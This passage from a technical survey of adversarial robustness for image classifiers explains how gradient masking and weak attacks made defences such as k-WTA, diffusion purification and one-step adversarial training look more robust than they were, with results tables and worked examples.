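EOT also fails if the attacker averages the wrong objective. Roth and colleagues proposed a detector that adds noise to an image and checks how much the logits change. They reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples, and it still caught most of them when the attack combined PGD with EOT. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that EOT made the adversarial examples resistant to noise, but PGD also made the classifier abnormally confident, which alone was enough to trigger the detector. Their attack instead changed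 each image until its logits matched those of a genuine image from another class. The simpler of the detector's two versions flagged 17% of the resulting images. When they applied EOT to this new objective, it flagged none, and the classifier was wrong every time.

### The nine defences from ICLR 2018

Athalye and colleagues examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, to find out how common obfuscated gradients were. They left out two with proofs of robustness and one that claimed to resist only black-box attacks. Seven of the remaining nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these seven completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially.

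| Defence | Kind of gradient | Data | Reported accuracy under attack | Accuracy under the new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations | Shattered, some also stochastic | ImageNet | Over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | None (a detector) | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | Tested with one-step attacks only | 0% |
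| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing | MNIST | Over 95% | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Not obfuscated | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |

The datasets and budgets differ, so the rows are not a ranking. Most of the CIFAR-10 figures use a max-norm budget of 0.031, but those for cascade adversarial training use 0.015.

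Some of the original tests were weak. Stochastic activation pruning switches off neurons at random, and its designers had tried only a single gradient step with a single random draw. Athalye and colleagues broke it by averaging ten draws per step and fixing a division by numbers close to zero that made the gradients explode. Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how far an image lies from its neighbours, and its designers did not intend it as a defence. They had attacked it by following the gradient of this measure and never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the measure and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector based on the measure passed 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images.

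Several of these defences had a second version that added adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, which fell to 30% under BPDA. Adversarial training alone kept accuracy at 47%, so adding the encoding made the network less robust.

### A loss that jumps: k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to destroy the gradient on purpose. Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with one that keeps the $k$ largest values in a layer and sets all the others to zero:

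$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a layer has outputs 3.00, 2.00, 1.99 and 0.50 and $k = 2$, the next layer receives 3.00, 2.00, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third output to 2.01, the next layer receives 3.00, 0, 2.01 and 0. The third neuron has replaced the second, and its weights are completely different, so the next layer's outputs jump. This can change the winners there too, and so on through the network. The gradient just before the jump does not reflect it. Xiao and colleagues proved that, for a layer with random weights, a wider layer needs a smaller change in its input to alter the set of winners.

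Xiao and colleagues tested networks that kept 10% of the values in each layer. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, an ordinarily trained network of this kind had 13.3% accuracy under PGD, against 0% for one with ReLU. With adversarial training, the new network had 51.4% and the ReLU network 46.3%. An iterative attack with momentum was only slightly more effective than PGD, leaving the new network with 13.1% accuracy after ordinary training and 50.7% after adversarial training. Transfer attacks were much less effective than either, which the researchers took as a sign that the defence did not have the usual problem of obfuscated gradients. They also expected BPDA to fail, because every layer would need a stand-in and the errors would accumulate.

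Tramèr and colleagues replied that transfer attacks are often weak, so their failure proves little. They plotted the gap between the correct logit and the next-highest one as they moved away from an image in a random direction. The gap stayed roughly constant, jumped, then levelled off again, all within a change of 0.1% of the input. A gradient computed on one of these plateaus gives no useful information about the gap beyond it. When they ran PGD for 400 steps, the loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance.

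They therefore smoothed the loss by adding noise of their own. At each step, they averaged gradients from $M = 20{,}000$ points around the image:

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \big[\nabla_x L(x + \delta_j, y) + \nabla_x L(x - \delta_j, y)\big], \qquad \delta_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I), \quad \sigma = 8/255 .$$

The original formula has a different constant in front, which does not affect the direction. The noise is as large as the attack budget, so the average covers many plateaus. It includes the slopes of the plateaus but not the jumps between them, so it was not guaranteed to point the right way, though in practice it did. After 100 steps, or two million gradients per image, accuracy was 0% for the ordinarily trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one, so the defence had again made adversarial training less effective.

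Less averaging gives a less accurate estimate of robustness. Pintor and colleagues measured 67% accuracy with the original attack and, depending on the loss, 35% or 28% with APGD, which includes momentum. Using 2,000 noisy points per step and more steps lowered accuracy to 9%, and their diagnostics suggested that the attack had not converged on some images even then. Croce and Hein's four attacks together left the same defence with 18.50% accuracy.

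### Ensemble Everything Everywhere

In 2024, Fort and Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that combines randomness with a step that masks gradients. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds noise to each and feeds them to one network. Small classifiers attached to the network's intermediate layers each produce a set of logits, and a rule called CrossMax combines these sets. CrossMax subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest resulting score from all of that class's scores, and takes the third-highest score for each class.

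The reported robust accuracy was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Changing a blank image to increase its score for "cat" produced cat-like features, as it does with truly robust networks. This unusual evidence suggested that the gradients were meaningful, which made the reported accuracy more believable.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice around an image and found many tall spikes. When they fixed the defense's random choices, the surface became much smoother but still had a significant local minimum. When they averaged the loss over many random draws, the overall shape became visible, though small spikes remained.

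They then trained the defence with its released code and built up an attack in stages. The budget was 8/255 in the max-norm, and each figure is an average over ten runs on 100 images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack, as in the original evaluation | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
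| The same, with EOT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more draws and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result per image, including adapted APGD | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax when building the adversarial examples. Zhang and colleagues built them on a copy of the model that simply averaged all the layers' logits, then tested them on the real defence. For each class, CrossMax's result depends on only two layers at a time, the one with the highest score and the one with the third-highest. Which layers these are can change as the image changes, which may be why CrossMax is so hard to optimise through.

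AutoAttack failed here mainly because it attacked the defence without modifying it first. Even plain PGD beat it, and Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because PGD's 500 steps made it less sensitive to the noise. AutoAttack's search algorithm was adequate, since its core, APGD, cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 16.4% when they ran it on the copy without CrossMax and averaged 100 draws per step.

The first version of their study had an error in the opposite direction, which Fort discovered. They ran several attacks in sequence and measured each attack's budget from the previous attack's output, so the total change could be many times larger than allowed. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy only if the adversarial examples are valid, so Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images and check them with a separate program.

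### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion models generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. A diffusion-based purifier adds noise to the input, which is meant to drown out the attacker's changes, and then uses such a model to remove the noise before classification. DiffPure, the best-known example, takes 100 denoising steps on CIFAR-10, and each step runs a large network. The defence is therefore random and very deep. *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed AutoAttack's failure against DiffPure to vanishing or exploding gradients, high memory use and randomness.

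The usual way to compute the gradient stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes more memory than a graphics processor has, so researchers used other methods. The original evaluation of DiffPure used the adjoint method, an approximation that *ADBM* (2024) lists among the flawed attacks on this defence. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023), Lee and Kim asked whether BPDA was still the strongest option and proposed a surrogate purifier with fewer, larger steps, through which the attacker can differentiate. A third method, checkpointing, stores only the image after each step and recomputes the other intermediate results when calculating the gradient. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) used it to run PGD with the full gradient, and found that DiffPure and a related defence, GDMP, were less robust than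 their designers had claimed.

Checkpointing gives the exact gradient only if the recomputation matches the forward pass. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found faults in every earlier implementation they examined and wrote a corrected one. The table compares robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when the evaluator purifies each finished adversarial example once.

| How the attack got its gradient | DiffPure | GDMP |
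|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the purifier | – | 90.06% |
| BPDA | – | 75.59% |
| Adjoint method | 70.64% | – |
| Earlier checkpointing | 62.11% | – |
| Surrogate with fewer steps | 48.28% | 24.53% |
| Corrected checkpointing | 48.05% | 19.53% |

The rows come from different studies that used different test images, so gaps of a point or two mean little. The larger gaps are between attacks on the same defence.

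One fault was a rounding error. A widely used software library stores the time of each denoising step in a different number format from the one used in the recomputation. This mismatch adds a small error at every step, and over DiffPure's 100 steps, the accumulated error on a test image was as large as the gradient itself. Another fault affected purifiers such as GDMP, which compare the image with the original input at each step to keep the two similar. The input therefore also affects the result through these comparisons, but earlier attacks left this effect out of the gradient.

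The omission invalidated the evaluation of a defence called MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only for these comparisons. The missing route was therefore the gradient's only path to the input. The reported robust accuracy was 92.67%. With the corrected gradient, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.78% when the classifier took a majority vote over 128 purified copies, and 2.73% when a single error among the 128 counted as a success for the attacker.

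The robust accuracy of a random defence depends on how the evaluator counts errors. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, Kassis and colleagues measured 35.16% with one purification, 17.19% when a single error in ten purifications counted as a failure, and 39.45% with a majority vote over ten. A vote over 128 purified copies raised accuracy to 47.72%, even though the attack also averaged more gradients. Under the single-error rule, BPDA, which uses a crude approximation of the gradient, reduced accuracy to 32.81%, while an earlier attack that supposedly used the full gradient, but computed it incorrectly, reduced it only to 36.91%.

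Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argued in *DiffHammer* that EOT weakens the attack by averaging over all purifications, and that the attacker should concentrate on the vulnerable ones. Kassis and colleagues reran this method with corrected gradients and a majority vote over ten copies. It beat plain averaging by 3 images out of 256 on DiffPure, but was clearly worse on GDMP, where it left 25.39% accuracy against 16.8% for averaging. The advantage Wang and colleagues measured probably came from the faulty gradients they used for the comparison.

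Majority voting still gave DiffPure some protection against changes within the max-norm budget. Kassis and colleagues overcame it with smooth changes that spread over neighbouring pixels, which the added noise does not easily drown out. This attack left at most 3.13% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but that figure is not comparable with the others because the attack limits changes by visual similarity instead of the max-norm. *TARO* (2026) repeated the attack on two standard purifiers and measured 0.0% accuracy for both. It also proposed a new purifier that held up substantially better. That test averaged 20 draws per gradient, whereas Kassis and colleagues used 128 for this attack. They found that the noise in DiffPure's gradients keeps falling until about 64 draws, so averaging more draws might lower the new purifier's score.

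## Gradient masking that arises during training

Even a fully differentiable network with no randomness and no unusually long computation can have misleading gradients. Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss. If that loss depends on an attack, training may produce weights that make the attack fail without making the network robust. This effect is unintended, and there is no faulty layer for the evaluator to notice or replace.

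### Training on one-step attacks

Adversarial training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low even at the worst point within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Adversarial training uses an attack to approximate the inner maximum for every training image. Ten steps of PGD make training roughly ten times slower, so researchers have often used a single FGSM step. The training loss then measures the network's error only at the point FGSM reaches. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that this loss can be small either because the network has no adversarial examples near $x$ or because its gradient at $x$ doesn't lead to the many that exist.

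Suppose the image is a single pixel. The loss is 3 at $x-\epsilon$. To the right of $x$, it rises slightly, then falls to 0.1 at $x+\epsilon$. The slope at $x$ is positive, so FGSM moves to $x+\epsilon$, where the loss is 0.1. The training loss doesn't include the loss at $x-\epsilon$, so nothing in it pushes the 3 down.

Tramèr and colleagues found this state in a version of Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier, that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step examples. The table gives error rates at a budget of 16/256, so a higher rate means a stronger attack. The one-step attack is a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

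| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step, transferred from Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then a gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the ordinary network, the direct attack is much stronger than the transferred one, and two gradient steps work better than a random step followed by a gradient step. On the adversarially trained network, the transferred attack is stronger, and starting with a random step works better because the gradient at the image is a worse guide than a random direction.

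The gradient had not vanished after adversarial training, since its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network. But the cosine between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. FGSM examples made on the adversarially trained network also fooled other networks less often: Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of them, compared with 39.2% of those made on the ordinary network. Training had therefore weakened the attack itself, rather than merely teaching the network to recognise FGSM examples.

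Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy. It trains a network partly on adversarial examples generated from other networks whose weights stay fixed, so the network cannot weaken those examples by changing its own loss surface. They tested it with 20 attacks transferred from networks not used in training. The strongest attack produced an error rate of 40.8% on the Inception v3 trained with one-step attacks, and 34.0% and 33.4% on the two ensemble-trained versions.

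Ensemble training also improved the gradients. The one-step attack had reached 19% of the loss of an iterative attack on the ordinary network but only 7% on the one-step-trained network. Ensemble training raised this to 13% and 18%. It therefore reduced the masking, and it gave some protection against transfer attacks, but white-box attacks with several steps or a random first step still succeeded about as often as before. Later transfer attacks, some using momentum, were more successful, and the best reduced the accuracy of the most robust ensemble-trained model to 22%.

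### Catastrophic overfitting

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed in *Fast is better than free* that training on FGSM examples can produce real robustness if each attack starts from a random point within the budget. On CIFAR-10, this training took 12 minutes, compared with 69 minutes for seven-step PGD training with the same speed-ups. But small changes to the training procedure destroyed the robustness. The table gives accuracy at $\epsilon = 8/255$ against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

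| Attack used in training | Unmodified images | Under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image itself, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, with training stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random point, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% |

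The networks that ended at 0% had been fairly robust earlier in training, then lost their robustness very suddenly. Wong and colleagues called this catastrophic overfitting. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd pass through the training data, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Someone testing only with FGSM would have concluded that robustness had doubled. Wong and colleagues found that five steps of PGD on a single batch of training images were enough to detect the collapse and stop training in time.

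Wong and colleagues suspected that FGSM examples vary too little. FGSM started from the original image changes almost every pixel by exactly $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, so the network might become robust only at those values. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training on PGD examples with every pixel's change set to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training, so the lack of variety did not make the network less robust.

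Their explanation is that a random start makes the total change shorter on average, which keeps it closer to the region where the gradient at the starting point is still accurate. With the recommended step of 10/255, the average length matches that of plain FGSM with a step of about 7/255. Training with that smaller step and no randomness gave 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step of 8/255, all with early stopping. The random start only postpones the problem to larger budgets. It worked up to a budget of 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%.

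To measure how quickly the gradient changes within the budget, they compared its direction at the image with its direction at a random point nearby:

$$\text{gradient alignment} = \mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(x,y),\, \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\big)\big], \qquad \eta \text{ uniform in } [-\epsilon, \epsilon]^d .$$

If the loss is linear within the perturbation budget, the alignment is 1 and FGSM finds the point of highest loss exactly. During the collapse, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

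The same thing happened in a network with one convolutional layer and four filters, small enough to inspect. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise. On an unmodified image, its outputs were mostly negative, so the ReLU set them to zero. A little random noise made nearly half of them positive, so the gradient at the noisy image came from a largely different set of neurons. Removing this filter raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not find particular filters responsible in deep networks.

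Their fix, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to one minus the alignment. It makes FGSM training about three times slower. At a budget of 8/255, accuracy under PGD was 47.58%, close to the 50.04% from ten-step PGD training. At 16/255, it was 28.88%, compared with 33.24% for ten-step training and zero for FGSM with a random start. Because a penalty on the gradient could cause masking, they also ran AutoAttack, under which accuracy was 44.54% at 8/255 and 20.56% at 16/255. The drop at 8/255 is typical of models first tested with PGD. At 16/255, the drop is more than a quarter of the PGD figure, so PGD was less reliable at the larger budget.

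Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports it in training with one-step DeepFool, an attack that aims for the nearest decision boundary. Two-step PGD training can also fail. At 16/255, five runs averaged 9.92% with a standard deviation of 14 points.

Researchers still disagree about what causes the collapse. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) found that the network almost completely forgets features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a planted trigger. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) attributes the collapse to drift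 in the weights.

### Label smoothing

PGD still finds adversarial examples after catastrophic overfitting, but other changes to training can make even PGD fail. One is label smoothing, which replaces a label such as "100% cat" with a less certain one. With a smoothing factor $s$ and $K$ classes, the correct class gets a probability of $1 - s$ and each of the others gets $s/(K-1)$.

To study its effect, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Guidance Through Surrogate*, built a training method called Mask-AT. For each CIFAR-10 image, it

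1. adds uniform noise of up to six times the budget;
2. takes one FGSM step;
3. clips the result back into the budget;
4. trains on the result with a smoothed label, which at $s = 0.75$ gives the correct class 25% and each other class about 8%.

Without smoothing, a network trained this way had 0% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD. Raising the smoothing parameter $s$ to 0.75, with no other change, increased its accuracy to about 75%. The training examples are unlikely to have made the network truly robust, because they are mostly random noise. An FGSM step of size $\epsilon$ cannot affect a pixel whose noise exceeds $2\epsilon$, since clipping returns the pixel to the same limit whichever direction the step takes. Two-thirds of the pixels have noise this large.

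Naseer and colleagues then attacked a larger network with a guided version of PGD. This attack changes the input to move the target's logits away from their original values and towards those of a second network without gradient masking. They also tested two published defences that use heavy smoothing, Feature Scattering and AvMixup. The table gives robust accuracy at 8/255.

| Training method | Data | PGD, 100 steps | PGD with margin loss, 100 steps | Guided attack, 50 steps |
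|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask-AT | CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 64.6% | 29.7% |
| Feature Scattering | CIFAR-10 | 68.6% | 60.6% | 40.9% |
| AvMixup | CIFAR-10 | 70.4% | 59.7% | 46.4% |
| PGD training with smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 45.8% | 44.7% |
| Mask-AT | CIFAR-100 | 39.5% | 25.2% | 1.6% |
| Feature Scattering | CIFAR-100 | 42.0% | 24.6% | 1.1% |
| AvMixup | CIFAR-100 | 43.2% | 27.4% | 1.9% |

Smoothing did little harm to the evaluation of the network trained on multi-step PGD, so the masking seems to require both smoothing and a weak training attack. Changing the attack's loss can sometimes expose masking without a second network. For the CIFAR-100 version of Feature Scattering, accuracy under APGD was 44.8% with the cross-entropy loss but only 3.0% with the DLR loss.

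Naseer and colleagues explain the masking by arguing that smoothed labels always produce weaker gradients during training, which leaves the loss flat near the training images. Their experiments are better evidence than this derivation, because smoothed labels can also produce stronger gradients. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the correct class's logit is that class's probability minus its label. If the network gives the class a probability of 99%, the derivative is −0.01 with an ordinary label and 0.74 with a label of 25%.

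### TRADES

TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training from 2019, sometimes masks gradients even though its training attack takes several steps. It minimises

$$L(x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how much the network's probabilities change when the image does. The second term compares two outputs of the network and does not involve the correct label.

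Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained networks on CIFAR-100 with identical settings and different random seeds. Two of the runs gave these accuracies:

| Attack | Regular run | Unstable run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD with cross-entropy | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 24.26% | 12.15% |
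| AutoAttack | 20.27% | 10.42% |

A researcher choosing between these networks by their accuracy on unmodified images and under PGD would pick the second, which is about half as robust. Even with momentum, APGD failed on many images where Square Attack succeeded.

Li and colleagues trained ten networks at each of several settings and counted a run as unstable if accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. With $\beta = 1$, every run was unstable. With $\beta = 3$ and a learning rate of 0.1, all ten runs were unstable for batches of 128 images, seven for batches of 256 and none for batches of 512. With $\beta = 6$, at most one run per setting was unstable. Lower learning rates also made instability less common, while datasets with more classes made it more common.

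In the unstable run that Li and colleagues examined, accuracy on the attacked training images sometimes rose above accuracy on the unmodified ones, so the attack was making images easier to classify. At the same time, the gradient of the KL term with respect to the weights spiked, while that of the cross-entropy term stayed fairly steady. This suggests that the network had learned to keep its outputs similar along the paths the training attack took. Some runs later recovered without intervention. They recommend checking during training how well the attack converges, and adding Gaussian noise to the images when it converges badly.

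### A differentiable front end

The most extreme case arose after very little training. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a denoising network in front of an ordinary image classifier. They froze the classifier and trained only the denoising network on PGD examples, for at most one epoch and with a learning rate of around $10^{-6}$. Every part was differentiable, and the denoising network had a skip connection, which adds the input directly to the output and normally helps gradients pass through.

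The table shows accuracy for an 18-layer ResNet with the front end attached. The budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 70% |
| PGD, 50 steps and 5 restarts | 88% | 68% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 75% | 28% |
| PGD with slopes estimated from the outputs | 5% | 23% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 2% |
| BPDA | 0% | 0% |

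Without the front end, PGD reduced the accuracy of both classifiers to 0%. The two attacks that used only outputs reduced it to 3% and 1% on CIFAR-10, and to 23% and 2% on ImageNet, almost the same as with the front end. The front end had therefore protected the classifiers only against attacks that used its gradient. BPDA worked because the front end barely altered the image.

Boytsov and colleagues got similar results with several architectures, and none of their attempts failed. They found no numerical faults and did not establish why such slight training has this effect. Even when they raised the perturbation budget until the attacker could replace the whole image, the gradient attack did not reduce accuracy to zero, which is further evidence of masking.

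An evaluator who ran all of AutoAttack on a single model would have noticed the masking from the Square Attack results. Square Attack was much less effective when Boytsov and colleagues combined three such models and chose one at random for each prediction. For one ensemble, they first trained the classifiers with ordinary adversarial training at a budget of 2/255. The ensemble's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% under AutoAttack's version for randomised models followed by Square Attack, but 18.2% on adversarial examples transferred from the classifiers without their front ends.

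### Differentially private training

Masking can also arise when training involves no attack. Differential privacy limits how much a trained network can reveal about any one training example. The usual method, DP-SGD, clips each example's gradient to a maximum length $C$ and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ before updating the weights. These gradients are taken with respect to the weights, but the noise also affects the gradient that an attacker later computes with respect to an image.

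Earlier research had suggested that some privacy settings make networks more robust. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, repeated the test on MNIST with a small convolutional network. At a max-norm budget of 0.3, PGD's success rate reached 100% on the network trained without privacy, but with $C = 10$ and $\sigma$ of 2 or 3 it levelled off below 100% after about ten steps.

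They then used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted label. It starts from a misclassified image and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, it succeeded on 98.3% of images for $\sigma = 2$ and 93.6% for $\sigma = 3$, but on only 19.1% for the non-private network. The private networks, which had seemed more robust, were therefore far more vulnerable. More of their gradients were exactly zero, and the rest were much larger than usual. At one layer, they ranged from −200 to 200 instead of −10 to 10.

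The effect depends on the architecture, since the same settings caused no plateau in LeNet, another small network. Boenisch and colleagues also found three settings that masked the first network's gradients from Carlini and Wagner's logit-based attack. That attack needed $\ell_2$ changes of 1.34 to 1.82 to succeed on every image, compared with 1.20 for the non-private network, which made all three appear more robust. The Boundary Attack made them appear much less robust, succeeding on 80.7% to 95.3% of images within a budget of 1.

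## How an attack gets stuck at a local optimum

An attack can fail even when every gradient it computes is accurate. PGD uses only the slope at its current point, which does not reveal the loss elsewhere in the budget. It may climb a low peak, stall in a flat region, jump back and forth across a peak, stop in a corner of the allowed box, or head for a wrong class it cannot reach when it could reach another.

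### A lower peak and a cycle in one dimension

Suppose the attacker may change a single pixel by up to 8 brightness levels in either direction. The classifier has two classes, so it errs once the loss exceeds $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. The loss follows straight lines between these points:

| Change to the pixel | −8 | −2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Any change below about −4.5 is an adversarial example. An attack with a step of 2 starts at 0, where the loss is 0.26 and rises to the right. It then

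1. moves to 2, where the loss is 0.42 and still rises to the right;
2. moves to 4, where the loss is 0.46 and rises to the left;
3. moves back to 2, and repeats the last two moves forever.

The attack cycles because its step is too long to land on the peak at 3. A step of 1 would land there, but the classifier would still be right because the loss at that peak is only 0.5. The cycling makes it harder to see that the attack is also on the wrong peak.

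A random start has a 37.5% chance of landing to the left of −2, and from there the attack climbs to −8 and succeeds. With ten random starts, at least one succeeds 99% of the time. A step size of 16 also works, because clipping stops the first move at 8 and the second move ends at −8. A step size of 8 fails, because the attack alternates between 0 and 8.

If the loss were constant between −2 and 8, the gradient there would be zero and an attack starting at 0 would not move. If the loss sloped even slightly, a sign step would still be full size, in the direction of the slope. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) gives a recent example of a flatter loss surface. Its classifiers, trained by reinforcement learning, had smaller loss gradients than ordinary ones and disrupted gradient attacks, but they remained vulnerable. Small gradients alone would not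 stop an attack that uses only their signs, so the gradient directions had probably become less useful too.

### Cycles and corners at the edge of the budget

Ordinary gradient ascent takes shorter steps as the slope flattens towards a peak, but a sign step of size $\alpha$ moves each coordinate by $\alpha$ however small the slope is. Since $\operatorname{sign}(g_i) = g_i/|g_i|$, it equals a gradient step of size $\alpha/|g_i|$, which grows as the slope shrinks. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that such a step size can prevent convergence even on convex problems, where every local optimum is global. Croce and Hein make the same criticism of fixed step sizes in general.

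Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, measured how often cycles occur. In PGD with a fixed step size, each step is determined by the current point alone, so a run that returns to an earlier point will repeat the same moves forever. They attacked 12 robust models with up to 1,000 steps per image and stopped a run as soon as it repeated a point. On eight models, the unsuccessful runs lasted 35 to 98 steps on average. On two others they lasted about 540 and 580 steps, and on the last two nearly all of them ran the full 1,000 steps.

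Many of these cycles alternated between two points. All the cycles lay on the boundary of the budget, unlike the one in the one-dimensional example. An image has thousands of pixel values, and most can stay at their limits while a few switch back and forth. In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled at about 0.7. For vectors of +1 and −1, the similarity is $1 - 2f$, where $f$ is the fraction of entries that differ, so about 15% of the entries changed sign at each step. The other 85% kept the same sign, so every step pushed those pixel values in the same direction. Because the image returned to the same point every two steps, those values must already have been at their limits.

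An attack that cycles has not necessarily missed an adversarial example, because the nearest one may lie just outside the budget. Doldo and colleagues' PGD figures were within 1 percentage point of a stronger ensemble of attacks on all but one of the ImageNet models, within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. Cycling therefore made PGD miss few adversarial examples on most of these models.

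An attack can also stop moving altogether. If every pixel is at its limit and the gradient points outwards, projection cancels each step. Take two pixels whose changes $a$ and $b$, measured as fractions of $\epsilon$, give a loss of

$$L = ab + 0.1(a+b), \qquad \nabla L = (b + 0.1,\; a + 0.1).$$

The loss is 1.2 at the corner $(1, 1)$ and 0.8 at $(-1, -1)$. The gradient points out of the box at both corners, so PGD stays at whichever it reaches first. If the label changes at a loss of 1, only $(1, 1)$ is an adversarial example. Shorter steps would not get PGD out of $(-1, -1)$, because every small move back into the box lowers the loss.

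Sign steps make corners more likely because they move every pixel by the same amount, even those that barely affect the loss. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) attributes PGD's advantage over a simple raw-gradient version to this push towards the limits. However, the paper's own raw-gradient method beat PGD in a seven-step test while leaving fewer pixels at their limits, so the best adversarial examples don't necessarily lie in corners.

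### Heading for the wrong class

An untargeted attack usually climbs towards whichever wrong class is strongest at its current point. That class may be out of reach. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, illustrate this with a one-dimensional linear classifier that has three classes. Class 0 is correct, and the attack raises the margin loss

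$$\max(z_1, z_2) - z_0 .$$

To the right of the image, class 1 gains on class 0 but doesn't overtake it within the budget. To the left, class 2 overtakes class 0. A run that starts in the right half moves towards class 1 and fails at the right-hand limit, while a run that starts in the left half succeeds. With two random starts, the probability that at least one succeeds is therefore $1 - 0.5^2 = 75\%$. In a less favourable version of the example, the probability is 25%.

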